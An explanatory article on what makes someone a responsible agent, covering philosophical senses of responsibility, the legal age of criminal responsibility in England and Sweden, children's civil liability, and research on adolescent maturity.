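# What Is a Responsible Agent? Age, Maturity, Legal Accountability and Artificial Agents

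## What does it mean to call someone a responsible agent?

A responsible agent is, roughly, a being that others can fairly ask to answer for its conduct and can praise or blame for it. Most healthy adults qualify and newborn babies do not. The disputed cases include older children, people with a serious mental illness, companies, and lately AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers all use the idea, but the word "responsible" has several meanings, and people who disagree about whether somebody is responsible often just mean different things by it.

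A youth court in England, where criminal responsibility begins at ten, convicts a ten-year-old boy of stealing a bicycle. A sixteen-year-old girl keeps her promises, thinks before she acts and looks after her brothers while their mother works nights. A forty-year-old man sets fire to a neighbour's house while delusional, and a jury finds him not guilty by reason of insanity.

Which of the three is responsible depends on what the word means. If it means having caused harm, the boy and the man are responsible and the girl is not. If it means that a court can convict someone, the boy is responsible and the man, who is thirty years older, is not. People would call only the girl "a responsible person", and they would mean it as praise. If the word means understanding what one is doing and acting accordingly, the girl is by far the most responsible, the boy is partly responsible, and the man, at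 least on that night, was not responsible at all.

### Hart's sea captain

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted out these meanings in a 1967 essay, reprinted the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. The essay begins with a story that uses the word as often as he could manage. Karin Boxer goes through the story phrase by phrase in the first chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*.

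A ship's captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night, and the ship sinks, killing everyone aboard except him. He is rumoured to have been insane, but the doctors consider him responsible for his actions. He maintains that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck, but criminal and civil courts both find him responsible, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

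Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility". The first, role-responsibility, covers the duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to keep his passengers safe. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a responsibility in this sense. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty but hardly a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that this is because responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need attention over a long time.

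Being causally responsible for something just means having brought it about. In this sense, the captain can say that the storms were responsible for the wreck, even though weather has no duties and no guilt. Hart noted that verb tense can signal this sense in English. We say that a living man *was* responsible for a wreck when we mean that he caused it, and that he *is* responsible when we mean that he still has to answer for it.

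Liability-responsibility means having to answer for what happened, either legally (the captain is open to punishment and must pay damages) or morally (he is open to blame). The doctors meant capacity-responsibility. They were saying only that the captain had the abilities without which the charge would make no sense, not that he had done anything wrong. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes these abilities as the capacity to grasp the considerations relevant to one's actions and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour, and she traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

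The compliment to the sixteen-year-old does not fit comfortably into any of the four senses. Hart placed it under role-responsibility, since a responsible person in this sense takes her duties seriously. Boxer argues that it is a separate sense, and tests this by looking at its opposite, "irresponsible". A baby or a storm cannot be irresponsible, because only someone who already has responsibilities can neglect them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists responsibility as a virtue separately from responsible agency. The distinction matters because the drunken captain was thoroughly irresponsible but still a responsible agent throughout. If only careful and conscientious people counted as responsible agents, he would escape blame.

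The main disputes about responsible agency involve different senses of responsibility on Hart's list. The age at which a child can stand trial is a question of legal liability, while the age at which young people reach adult maturity is a question of capacity. Whether a young offender deserves less blame than an adult for the same act is a question of moral liability, although most of the evidence people bring to it concerns capacity. A company's liability for an oil spill is legal and often also involves a role, since the operator of a rig has a duty to keep it safe. This liability does not require the company to have the capacities of a person. Capacity is the relevant sense when people ask whether moral status depends on being a responsible agent, or whether any AI system is one. The fact that software caused a loss does not show that it is a responsible agent, because a storm can cause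 a loss too.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart and his American contemporary Joel Feinberg both encouraged a mistake about what the capacity is a capacity for, by letting its importance depend on the blame and punishment that may follow. Following J. R. Lucas, Gardner observes that in ordinary life, people who want to know who is responsible often want an answer to the question "Why did you do it?" He defines basic responsibility as the ability to answer that question as a rational being, by giving either a justification or an excuse. People justify an act by saying that they had good enough reason for it. On his account, they excuse it by admitting that they did not, but saying that they had good reason to be so frightened, angry or confused that they acted that way.

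The answer does not have to be a good one. If the boy says he took the bicycle because his friends dared him to, he is still offering a reason, though a weak one. A man who is pushed and falls on a bystander can only explain what physically caused the collision, because he had no reason for falling.

An advantage of Gardner's account is that it lets a person be responsible for some actions and not others. Babies cannot answer for anything they do. Once children begin to ask "why?", they soon learn to expect the question in return, and from then on the question is how much of their conduct they can answer for. Mental illness, too, tends to remove responsibility for only some actions. A woman who goes out in disguise because she is convinced the street cameras are following her cannot give a real reason for the disguise, but she may be able to explain why she missed an appointment. Similarly,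 the man who burned the house down might be responsible for his unpaid rent.

### Attributing an act, answering for it and being accountable

The American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses in which a person can be held responsible for an act. Suppose the sixteen-year-old girl for once behaves badly, pretending to be ill so that she can go to a party instead of visiting a friend in hospital. The lie is attributable to her because it comes from what she cares about. As Levy summarises the idea in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, it expresses who she is and where she stands. She may also be accountable for the lie, in which case her friend may demand an apology or stay cold with her for a month. Accountability adds the condition that it must be fair to treat her this way.

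Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, and one of her earlier examples illustrates the difference between attributability and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells the story of JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who is raised to be like his father. He imprisons and tortures his subjects, enjoys it, and has no wish to be different. Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. In Watson's terms, the cruelty is attributable to JoJo, but it is at least doubtful that he is accountable for it. T. M. Scanlon and several philosophers with similar views disagree. They hold that an agent can be blamed for any act that reflects his own judgments, however he came by them.

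Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third conception, answerability. We can ask the girl why she lied, meaning what she thought counted in favour of the party and against her friend, and expect her to give reasons. According to a review of his later book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Shoemaker matches each kind of responsibility to something people care about in one another. Attributability concerns character (is she callous?), answerability concerns judgment (did she really think the party mattered more?) and accountability concerns regard (how little did her friend matter to her?).

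Shoemaker separates these kinds of responsibility because most of us are unsure how to judge some real people. In *Responsibility From the Margins*, he discusses clinical depression, dementia, psychopathy, autism and intellectual disability, among other conditions, and concludes that agents with these conditions can be responsible in some ways and not in others.

Smith (2012), in a reply also entitled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, not one of three. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her own evaluation of reasons, including her deliberate acts, most of her beliefs and emotions, and many of her oversights. A person is not responsible for her height, because nobody could sensibly ask her to justify it. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has broken an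 obligation to somebody else, and she denies that attributability without answerability is responsibility.

Shoemaker and Smith disagree about a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love is attributable to her, because it belongs to her deepest self, but that she could not give reasons for it. Smith suspects that she does have reasons, which lie in the years she and her son have shared, since a woman who gave the baby up at birth would presumably not feel the same love. Smith concedes that this reply is unsatisfying, because she sees no way to settle by argument what the mother's love rests on. That seems right, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement.

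Shoemaker and Smith both put the demand for reasons at the centre of the ordinary case, so their disagreement matters less than one might expect for the idea of a responsible agent. It does matter for the boy with the bicycle. He can say why he took it, but if Shoemaker is right, that does not yet show him to be a proper target for the anger an adult thief would meet, because accountability requires more of an agent than answerability does. On Smith's view, he is answerable for wronging the owner and there is no further kind of responsibility to look for, though people could presumably still disagree about how severely to criticise him. Our opening definition mentions both answering and blame, so it does not assume that anyone who can answer for an act deserves blame for it.

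### Resentment, gratitude and small children

Outside the courts, people mostly hold each other responsible without any procedure, and often silently. Strawson (1963) centred his account on this practice in *Freedom and Resentment*, starting from how much we mind about other people's intentions. A man who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will not resent him in the same way. Similarly, a benefit calls for gratitude if somebody meant you to have it, but not if it was a lucky side effect. Indignation is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt is its counterpart in the wrongdoer. Strawson called these the reactive attitudes. He thought that to be prone to them is to demand some goodwill from other people, and the people we demand it from are the ones we treat as responsible.

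He then asked what makes resentment go away, and found two kinds of plea. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show only that the person did not fail to give goodwill on this occasion, and we still expect it from him. "He's only a child" changes how we see the person himself. Following Watson, the first kind is usually called an excuse and the second an exemption. *Holding others responsible* draws a related distinction between regarding someone as a responsible agent and holding that person responsible for particular conduct. Gardner similarly insists that a plea of infancy or insanity is a denial of responsibility and not an excuse, because anyone who offers an excuse thereby claims to be able to answer for their conduct. Much legal writing uses "excuse" more loosely, for any fact about the agent or the situation that removes or reduces blame. This wider usage is convenient, and harmless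 as long as one remembers the difference.

We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards people we exempt from responsibility. We think about how to manage, train or cure them. When a toddler bites, for example, we treat it as a problem to handle. We may feel fear, pity or even some kinds of love towards such people, but not resentment, and we can fight with them but not really quarrel with them.

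Strawson knew that this division was too crude for growing children. Parents cannot keep purely to either attitude, because a child is not yet capable of the full range of moral relations but is becoming more so all the time. A father who scolds his four-year-old for hitting her sister is training her and also, in a sort of rehearsal, blaming her, and there is no single moment when the rehearsal becomes real blame. If Strawson is right about this, any exact age at which responsibility begins is a line that legislators have imposed on a gradual change.

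Strawson was arguing against a rival account, put forward by Moritz Schlick in 1930, on which to ask who is responsible is only to ask whose future conduct a punishment or reward would change. This account is simple and makes responsibility testable. But a puppy also learns from scolding, and it is hard to see why the puppy would not count as responsible on Schlick's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at a person for a past wrong, whereas a policy of useful incentives has to consider everyone the sanction might influence. Strawson did not deny that blame is useful, but he objected that an account based on usefulness alone treats every offender as we treat a toddler.

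On one reading (Watson's), Strawson's view leaves no room for a community to be mistaken about who is responsible, because being responsible consists entirely in the practice of holding people responsible. If the people of a village sincerely resented toddlers, the toddlers would be responsible, and outsiders could not say that the villagers were wrong. Wallace grants that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but points out that those practices are themselves built around a commitment to fairness, which gives anyone a ground for criticising them. The definition of a responsible agent needs the word "fairly" because resentment is evidence of whom people regard as responsible, but does not prove that they are right.

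### Agents, patients and persons

An agent is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, such as a fox that digs its way into a henhouse. A moral agent is an agent that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can do right or wrong. A passenger who finds a wallet on a train and wonders whether to hand it in is a moral agent, but the fox is not. Gardner reports that Feinberg made the same point about dogs and infants, which he thought could kill but not murder.

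In ordinary adult life, moral agents and responsible agents are the same people. The terms differ mainly in emphasis, since "moral agent" describes what a being can do and "responsible agent" describes what others may fairly ask of it after it has acted. Boxer treats being a moral agent as a kind of role. On this view, an adult has the role for as long as she keeps her mental capacities, and her duty in it is to make sure that her own actions and character are what morality requires.

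A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, while most adults are both.

The remaining two terms are legal. A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a shipping company, which can own a ship, sue its insurers and owe damages to the families of people who drowned. Legal accountability means being subject to a legal finding of guilt or liability and its consequences. The boy with the bicycle is legally accountable for the theft, and his conviction is a finding of guilt.

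His conviction does not show that he has an adult's understanding or self-control, and it does not settle how his parents or the owner of the bicycle should feel about him. The law can also impose consequences without blame. After acquitting the man who burned down the house, a court may still send him to hospital against his will, without anyone thinking he deserves it. So someone who says that a ten-year-old is or is not responsible for a theft might be answering any of three questions: whether the law may impose consequences on him, whether he has the capacities of an adult, and whether it is fair to blame him.

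## At what age can a child be held to account in law?

The boy who stole the bicycle was ten and lived in England, where a court can convict him. He would have had to be twelve for a Scottish court to convict him, and fourteen for a German one. The age of criminal responsibility, below which a court cannot convict a child of a crime, varies this much even between countries with similar schools and similar attitudes to theft. Legislators in several places have changed it since the start of 2025. For centuries, English judges considered the individual child as well as the child's age. Parliament ended this practice in 1998, and the arguments it heard show what an age limit can and cannot do.

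### Seven and fourteen

Until the twentieth century, English judges used two age thresholds, seven and fourteen, in deciding whether a child could be held to account in law. Lord Phillips set out this history in the House of Lords case *R v JTB* (2009), drawing on the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale.

A child under seven could not be guilty of a felony. Judges presumed that a child that young lacked the discretion to tell good from evil, and they refused to hear evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this a conclusive presumption, though in effect it is a rule.

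From the age of fourteen, judges presumed that a person could discern good from evil, and he or she faced the same capital punishments as an adult. Hale gave public safety as a second reason. Youths between fourteen and twenty-one committed murders, burglaries and rapes every day, he wrote, and nobody's life or property would be safe if their age excused them.

Between a child's seventh and fourteenth birthdays, the courts presumed that the child was *doli incapax*, incapable of crime, but the prosecution could disprove it. The younger the child, the more evidence the prosecution needed. Hale wanted "strong and pregnant" evidence for children under twelve. If the evidence was good enough, the court could sentence the child to death.

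The prosecution had to prove everything it would have to prove against an adult, and also that the child knew at the time that he was doing something seriously wrong. If an eleven-year-old was accused of stealing a bicycle, for example, proving that he took it dishonestly and meant to keep it was not enough to convict him. In a 1918 trial, *R v Gorrie*, the judge told the jury that knowing the act was merely wrong was insufficient. In 1984 the Divisional Court added that the child need not have thought the act *morally* wrong, so long as he saw it as more than naughtiness or childish mischief. In Australia, where the doctrine survives, the High Court set a stricter test in 2016, requiring the child to have known that the act was morally wrong.

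Prosecutors could not rely on the act itself to prove that a child knew it was wrong. In 1845 a judge trying a ten-year-old for setting fire to a haystack told the jury that they could not infer guilty knowledge from the fire alone, and later courts followed him. Prosecutors needed other evidence, such as the word of a parent or teacher, or what the child had told the police. The solicitor Anthony Edwards recalled that a lawyer might therefore advise a young client to make no comment at the police station.

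The presumption led to some odd acquittals. Two boys of thirteen and eleven broke into a school, stole things and emptied twelve tubes of duplicating ink over the place. The magistrates convicted them, reasoning that ordinary boys of their ages would have known better. In 1981 the Divisional Court quashed the convictions because nobody had shown that these two had the understanding of ordinary boys. In 1992 it did the same for a boy of eleven who had thrown bricks at a police vehicle and run away, since he might have run only because he thought he had been naughty. Lord Justice Bingham agreed with the result very reluctantly, and complained that the presumption produced outcomes at odds with common sense.

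### How Parliament removed the middle band

Parliament first raised the lower age boundary. Section 50 of the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933* created a conclusive presumption that no child under eight can be guilty of any offence, and a 1963 Act raised the age to ten. The statutory age is ten, although the American legal scholar Stephen Morse gave the English age as twelve in a 2020 article. The common-law presumption continued to protect children aged ten to thirteen.

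"Cannot be guilty" is meant literally. In 1951, when the age of criminal responsibility was still eight, a court heard a case against two parents accused of receiving stolen property, a tricycle that their seven-year-old son had brought home. Because the boy could not commit theft, the tricycle was not stolen, and his parents could not be guilty of receiving it.

Critics of the middle band thought it harmed the children it protected. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued in 1954 that the knowledge test, which had once saved children from the gallows, now kept them from the probation officer and the foster parent. He argued that the test gave the most protection from correction to the children with the most warped moral standards. Mr Justice Laws took up the point forty years later, in the case of a twelve-year-old who had held the handlebars of a motorcycle while another youth tried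 to force the padlock. Laws thought the rule made it easier to convict children from good homes than the children most likely to offend, and that a bad upbringing should reduce the sentence but not affect the verdict. He also objected that no adult escapes conviction by failing to see that his crime is seriously wrong.

The House of Lords reversed his attempt to abolish the rule, holding that only Parliament could do so. Lord Lowry partly defended the rule, suggesting that it might have been meant to convict children whose better upbringing had made them morally responsible, and to spare the others. He admitted that this defence was not entirely satisfying.

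Laws and Lowry were really disagreeing about what a conviction is for. If it expresses blame, Lowry has the stronger argument. A child whom nobody has taught that stealing matters is in a position like that of JoJo, the dictator's son, and it is doubtful that a court can fairly blame him. If a conviction is mainly a way to bring a child under supervision, Laws is right that the rule excluded the children who most needed supervision. But a conviction is a strange way to help a child, since social services can take charge of him without a finding of guilt.

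In 1997 the government consulted on whether to abolish the presumption or reverse it. Reversal would have required a child of ten to thirteen to prove that he had not known his act was seriously wrong. Of the 180 people and bodies who responded on the point, 111 favoured abolition, 48 reversal and 21 keeping the existing law. Section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 then abolished "the rebuttable presumption" that a child of ten or over is incapable of committing an offence.

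That wording left open whether Parliament had removed only the presumption, so that a child could still raise incapacity as a defence if he could prove it. One minister had suggested this to the House of Lords, giving the example of a child with genuine learning difficulties. The question reached the highest court in *R v JTB*. A boy admitted sexual acts with younger boys when he was twelve, but told the police that he had not thought the acts were wrong. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, and the boy pleaded guilty to twelve counts.

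All five judges upheld the ruling. Lord Phillips accepted that the words of section 34 could not settle the matter on their own. He relied on the government's consultation paper and on the debates, in which Lord Goodhart had twice unsuccessfully proposed an amendment to preserve this defence.

A child in England cannot be guilty of an offence before his tenth birthday, but from that day he can be guilty on the same terms as a seventeen-year-old. The prosecution still has to prove intention, dishonesty or whatever else the offence requires, and his age still affects which court tries him and how it sentences him. But whether he understood that the act was seriously wrong no longer matters in itself.

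Elliott, in *Criminal responsibility and Children*, criticises this on the principle, associated with Hart, that only people with the capacity and freedom to choose should bear criminal responsibility. A rule that sets the age at ten, with no further test, is bound to hold some children responsible who lack that capacity. It is hard to say how many, and acquittals under the old presumption are no guide, because they included children who knew what they were doing but had kept quiet.

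### Ages in other countries

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the children's rights convention, would consider the English age too low with or without the presumption. According to CYP Now's *Age of criminal responsibility*, the committee said in 2007 that any age below twelve was internationally unacceptable. It has since recommended at least fourteen and welcomed fifteen or sixteen. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, has also called for fourteen.

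| Place | Lowest age | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| India | 7 | Courts presume incapacity until 12, but the prosecution can disprove it |
| England and Wales | 10 | None since 1998 |
| New Zealand | 10 | At 10 and 11, only for murder and manslaughter |
| Ireland | 10 | At 10 and 11, only for murder, manslaughter and the gravest sexual offences |
| Scotland | 12 | Raised from 8 by an Act of 2019 |
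| France | 13 | Special rules until 18 |
| Germany | 14 | Youth justice until 17, and for some immature adults under 21 |
| Argentina | 14 | Lowered from 16 in February 2026 |
| Sweden | 14 | Only for the gravest crimes; otherwise 15 |
| Norway | 15 | Special rules until 18 |

In the United States the minimum for federal crimes is eleven, and twenty-four states set no minimum at all.

These figures are less comparable than they look because a child below the official age can still face legal consequences. Portugal's age is sixteen, but a court there can send a twelve-year-old who offends to juvenile detention. Before the 2019 Act, Scottish prosecutors already could not take a child under twelve to court, but an eight-year-old who admitted an offence at a children's hearing, a welfare tribunal, received a criminal record.

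The age of criminal responsibility varies across Australia. In New South Wales and Queensland it is ten. The Northern Territory raised its age to twelve in 2023, but a new government returned it to ten the following year. In 2025, Victoria raised its age to twelve and the Australian Capital Territory raised its age to fourteen, with exceptions for some very serious offences at twelve and thirteen. A twelve-year-old who shoplifts in Canberra therefore cannot be prosecuted. If he shoplifts a few kilometres away in Queanbeyan, in New South Wales, the police can charge him, though the prosecution will have to rebut the presumption of *doli incapax*.

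The arguments for a high age mostly concern the child. Children are immature, a criminal record follows them into adult life, and a welfare agency can respond to the same behaviour without giving them a record. Supporters of a low age put more emphasis on victims and on public confidence that somebody will answer for a serious crime. South Koreans have debated along these lines for years whether to lower the age from fourteen to thirteen. In Sweden, another argument was decisive: adults were exploiting the age limit.

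### Sweden lowers the age to fourteen

Sweden's age of criminal responsibility had been fifteen since 1864. In January 2025 a government inquiry proposed temporarily lowering it to fourteen for grave crimes, and that autumn the government and its allies announced that they would lower it to thirteen. They could not get enough votes, and the government withdrew the plan in June 2026 (Gräsberg, 2026, *Förslaget om 13-åringar i fängelse dras tillbaka*) and returned to fourteen. According to Tastan Sevinc (2026), parliament approved this on 13 August by 281 votes to 66, with the opposition Social Democrats in favour.

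Karpmyr's *Nu kan 14-åringar dömas till fängelse* (2026) confirms that the law took effect on 10 September. It will run for five years, and courts have begun to use it. Omni's *Diakonen möter 14-åringar i häkte* describes a fourteen-year-old on remand in Stockholm. A deacon who visits the jail finds that teenagers struggle most with isolation in a seven-square-metre cell. The prison service expects the number of minors in Swedish prisons to rise from two in early autumn to 376 in 2030.

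The Swedish rule, unlike the English one, bars penal sanctions without ruling out that the child committed a crime. Under the Criminal Code, as quoted in the government's bill, Regeringen's *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026), a court may not impose a penal sanction for a crime that someone committed before turning fifteen. The new exception lets a court sentence someone who was fourteen at the time if the minimum penalty for the crime is at least four years in prison, or for attempting, preparing or conspiring to commit such a crime. Murder, aggravated rape and aggravated weapons offences qualify, but shoplifting does not.

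The government began its case with figures from the justice ministry, which reported that fifty-two children under fifteen were involved in court proceedings about murders or murder plots in 2025 (Justitiedepartementet, 2026). Teresa Carvalho, speaking for the Social Democrats in the debate on Justitieutskottet's *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026), said that the number of such children in murder cases had risen by more than 700 per cent since 2022. She said she did not think anyone wanted fourteen-year-olds in prison, but that gangs were increasingly using children to carry out killings and bombings.

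The age limit makes children useful recruits for gangs. A gang that sends a nineteen-year-old to shoot a rival may lose him to prison for many years, and he may inform on the gang to get a shorter sentence. A fourteen-year-old faced no criminal sentence, and the gang could replace him if he was caught. AzerNEWS's *Sweden votes to lower criminal responsibility age to 14* reports that the Swedish authorities see this as part of the reason gangs recruit minors.

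Prosecutors knew about the recruitment too, and many of them opposed the change. The prosecution authority warned that it could draw younger children into serious crime. If fourteen-year-olds become liable, a gang can approach thirteen-year-olds, and the same argument for lowering the age would then apply to them. The police and the prison service also criticised the change, and the secretary-general of the Swedish bar called it an experiment on children. Delo's *Švedska znižala starostno mejo kazenske odgovornosti na 14 let* reports that the government consulted 126 bodies, most of which opposed or criticised the measure. The Council on Legislation, whose judges examine bills before parliament votes, doubted that a lower age would curb youth crime or give victims the redress they needed.

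Punishing recruiters more severely could counter the incentive without changing the child's liability. The government also proposed this, in Regeringskansliet's *Skärpta straff för att involvera underåriga i kriminalitet* (2026). But recruiters are hard to find, because a boy who takes orders from an anonymous account on his phone may not know who sent them.

Denmark lowered its age of criminal responsibility from fifteen to fourteen in 2010, and researchers found no effect on the level of crime, according to Mediafax's *Suedia rupe barierele*. Denmark returned to fifteen two years later. This counts against the idea that the threat of conviction deters fourteen-year-olds in general. It is weaker evidence about Sweden, where the new rule covers only the gravest crimes and legislators also hope to influence the adults who recruit children.

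Mediafax also cites a finding by Sweden's national audit office that nine in ten young gang members held in youth homes reoffend. The government uses such figures to argue that social care has failed. They show that the homes work badly for this group, but not that prison would work better, since the same boys might reoffend just as often after a prison sentence.

Sweden lowered the age at which a child can be sentenced for taking part in a murder from fifteen to fourteen, for crimes committed from 10 September 2026. A fourteen-year-old was no more mature on that date than the day before. Legislators cited a wave of killings and the credibility of the justice system, and did not claim any new findings about the minds of fourteen-year-olds. They also gave the rule an end date, so the age could rise again without any change in children's maturity. According to the Hungarian daily Magyar Nemzet,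 in *Svédország most azt lépi meg, amiért korábban Orbán Viktort bírálták* (2026), the justice minister hoped, while the plan was still to lower the age to thirteen, that successful prevention would allow a return to fifteen by 2031.

Children's capacity to understand wrongdoing does not explain why a fourteen-year-old should answer for an aggravated weapons offence and not for shoplifting, which is among the first wrongs that parents teach children about. Capacity could at most explain other parts of the list of crimes, since a child presumably grasps that killing is wrong before he sees what is wrong with tax fraud.

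Children's capacity still limits the choice of age. Nobody in Stockholm proposed convicting five-year-olds, even though a gang could use them to carry parcels, and some people opposed an age of thirteen because they thought thirteen-year-olds were too young. Legislators choose an age of criminal responsibility from a range of ages at which *some* capacity is plausible, and much of the choice within that range is policy, so the age is a poor measure of when children become responsible agents.

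### Voting, contracts and damages

When Sweden held a general election three days after the new law took effect, a court could send a fourteen-year-old to prison for murder, but he could not vote until he was eighteen. Eighteen is also the Swedish age of majority, when the law starts to treat a person as an adult for most purposes. Younger people generally cannot borrow money or make binding contracts without their guardians' consent, although from sixteen they control what they earn from their own work. A politician from the opposition Centre Party criticised the earlier plan, saying that a thirteen-year-old was not even old enough to buy energy drinks.

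These ages can differ without contradiction because each rule has a different purpose. The contract rule protects a young person from sellers and lenders, who can easily take advantage of him. A murder charge concerns somebody else's life, and a boy may know that he must not shoot a stranger without understanding how compound interest increases a debt. So "old enough to be punished, old enough to vote" is a weak argument. The gap still needs a justification, however, and a wider gap is harder to justify. In England, where the age of majority is also eighteen, a child can get a criminal record eight years before he can sign most contracts.

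In the civil courts, which decide who must pay for a loss, English law sets no minimum age for liability in negligence, but the standard of care changes with age. The leading case is *Mullin v Richards*, reported in 1998. Two fifteen-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers at the end of a maths lesson when one snapped, and a fragment left Teresa Mullin with no useful sight in one eye. She sued her friend, and the trial judge found both girls careless and awarded Mullin half her damages.

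The Court of Appeal reversed him. It asked whether an ordinarily prudent and reasonable fifteen-year-old schoolgirl would have foreseen a real risk of injury, and found no basis for thinking she would. The game was common at the school, the teachers had not banned it, and there was no evidence that anyone had been hurt before. The court followed a 1966 Australian case in which a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened metal rod at a post and hit a girl in the eye. He was not liable either, because a boy of that age could not be expected to have an adult's foresight.

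Adults get no such allowance for inexperience. In England a learner driver on her first lesson must meet the standard of a competent driver, and is liable if she falls short. The law allows for a child's age by comparing her with an *ordinary* child of that age, so being unusually reckless for a fifteen-year-old would not have helped Heidi Richards.

The Divisional Court refused to make this comparison for the two boys with the duplicating ink, and insisted on evidence about their own understanding. The difference makes sense because the courts were deciding different questions. A criminal conviction would have declared the boys guilty, and it would be unfair to convict them because *other* boys would have known better. In the negligence case, somebody had already lost an eye, and the court had to decide which of two people should bear the cost. A finding of negligence may involve no feelings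 of guilt or blame, and often an insurer pays.

German law combines a fixed age with an assessment of the individual child. Children under seven owe no damages for harm they cause, and those aged seven to seventeen are liable only if they had enough insight to recognise their responsibility. English courts need to know what an ordinary child of a given age would foresee. In *Mullin* the judges inferred this from what happened at one Birmingham school, without any measurement of how well fifteen-year-olds judge risks.

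## When do people reach adult maturity?

Psychologists have compared thousands of teenagers with adults. Most of their studies find that by about sixteen, people reason nearly as well as adults when they are calm and have time to think. Self-restraint in exciting situations or among friends takes longer to mature, often into the twenties. The evidence is stronger for the finding about calm reasoning.

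### Two kinds of maturity

Cognitive capacity is the ability to reason, remember and plan when calm and unhurried. Psychosocial maturity is the ability to restrain oneself when excited, tempted or among peers. A girl uses her cognitive capacity to explain why it is dangerous to get into a car with a drunk driver. Whether she gets in when her friends are calling to her from the back seat depends more on her psychosocial maturity.

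Psychologists test cognitive capacity with short tasks, such as repeating a string of digits backwards or producing as many words as possible in one minute. In a common test of working memory, four letters appear on a screen and vanish, and the participant says whether a letter shown afterwards was among them.

Psychosocial maturity is harder to test because researchers can't recreate situations such as a robbery in a laboratory. Instead, they use questionnaires about resisting friends, and games that tempt people to be hasty. In one game, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. In another, the Iowa gambling task, they draw cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run, and are scored on how well they learn to avoid those decks. In the Tower of London, people move balls between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. How long they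 wait before the first move suggests whether they are planning.

### The study in eleven countries

In 2009 the psychologist Laurence Steinberg led a US study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (Mercurio, García-López and colleagues, 2020) reports that the study found logical reasoning and memory matured by age 16, but self-control and thinking about the future, especially around other people, did not fully mature until the twenties.

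Nearly all such research had come from Western countries, so Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, repeated the comparison with 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries: China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. (The country figures add up to 5,404, presumably before exclusions.) Staff recruited people in cities through flyers, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth, and tested each individually for two hours.

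The researchers combined backward digit span, working memory and verbal fluency into a score for cognitive capacity. The score for psychosocial maturity combined a questionnaire on resisting peers, the choice between money now and money later, the gambling task, and how long participants waited before their first move in the Tower of London task. The researchers used regression to test whether each score followed age in a straight line, a curve with one bend or a curve with two bends, and reported the most complex shape that was statistically significant.

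Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age ten and changed little after sixteen, while psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range. The researchers call this difference in timing a "maturity gap". Psychosocial maturity was still rising after eighteen, but because the line has no plateau, the result doesn't show at what age the rise stops. Age accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial scores. Some of the rest must be measurement error, but many teenagers evidently scored higher than many adults.

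The cognitive result was largely consistent across countries. In every country but Jordan, scores rose until about sixteen and then levelled off, although in China, Colombia, India and Thailand they rose slightly again towards thirty. The age pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more. Psychosocial maturity rose linearly with age in seven countries, levelled off in the twenties in the United States, and declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia. In Jordan and Kenya it showed no significant relation to age. The researchers had expected some variation because societies differ in how much self-restraint they expect of young people.

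*Coming of Age* (Icenogle, 2018), an earlier dissertation on the same sample, puts more weight on the exceptions. In some countries, self-restraint reached the adult level at the same age as cognitive capacity or earlier. The dissertation concludes that separate legal ages for the two kinds of maturity are reasonable "at least in the U.S.", but that it is unclear how the results should inform policy elsewhere. The abstract of the 2019 article recommends separate ages without limiting this to the U.S., but the dissertation's more cautious conclusion seems to fit the results better.

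The study was also cross-sectional, meaning that it compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow them as they grew up. If thirty-year-olds in Medellín score lower than twenty-five-year-olds, they may have lost some self-restraint, or they may have had a worse education and always scored lower. Researchers cannot tell which from a cross-sectional study.

### Following people as they grow up

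*A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 1,093 young people at about ages 10, 14, 17 and 21. Executive function is the set of mental skills people use to hold information in mind, override a habit and switch between tasks, and it overlaps heavily with cognitive capacity. The average working-memory score, out of 8, was 6.1 at age 10, 6.6 at 14, 7.1 at 17 and 6.9 at 21. The small fall at 21 may mean little, because the last round took place during the pandemic, some sites dropped out, and some participants tested themselves on their own computers.

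Starting points and rates of improvement differed across the sites, with no clear pattern. The Kenyan participants improved fastest on working memory and the Tower of London, but did not improve on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Folker and colleagues stress that children tend to keep their place relative to their peers, but the correlations between scores at ten and seventeen were weak, at 0.32 for working memory and 0.18 for the Tower of London. Unreliable tests would also lower these correlations.

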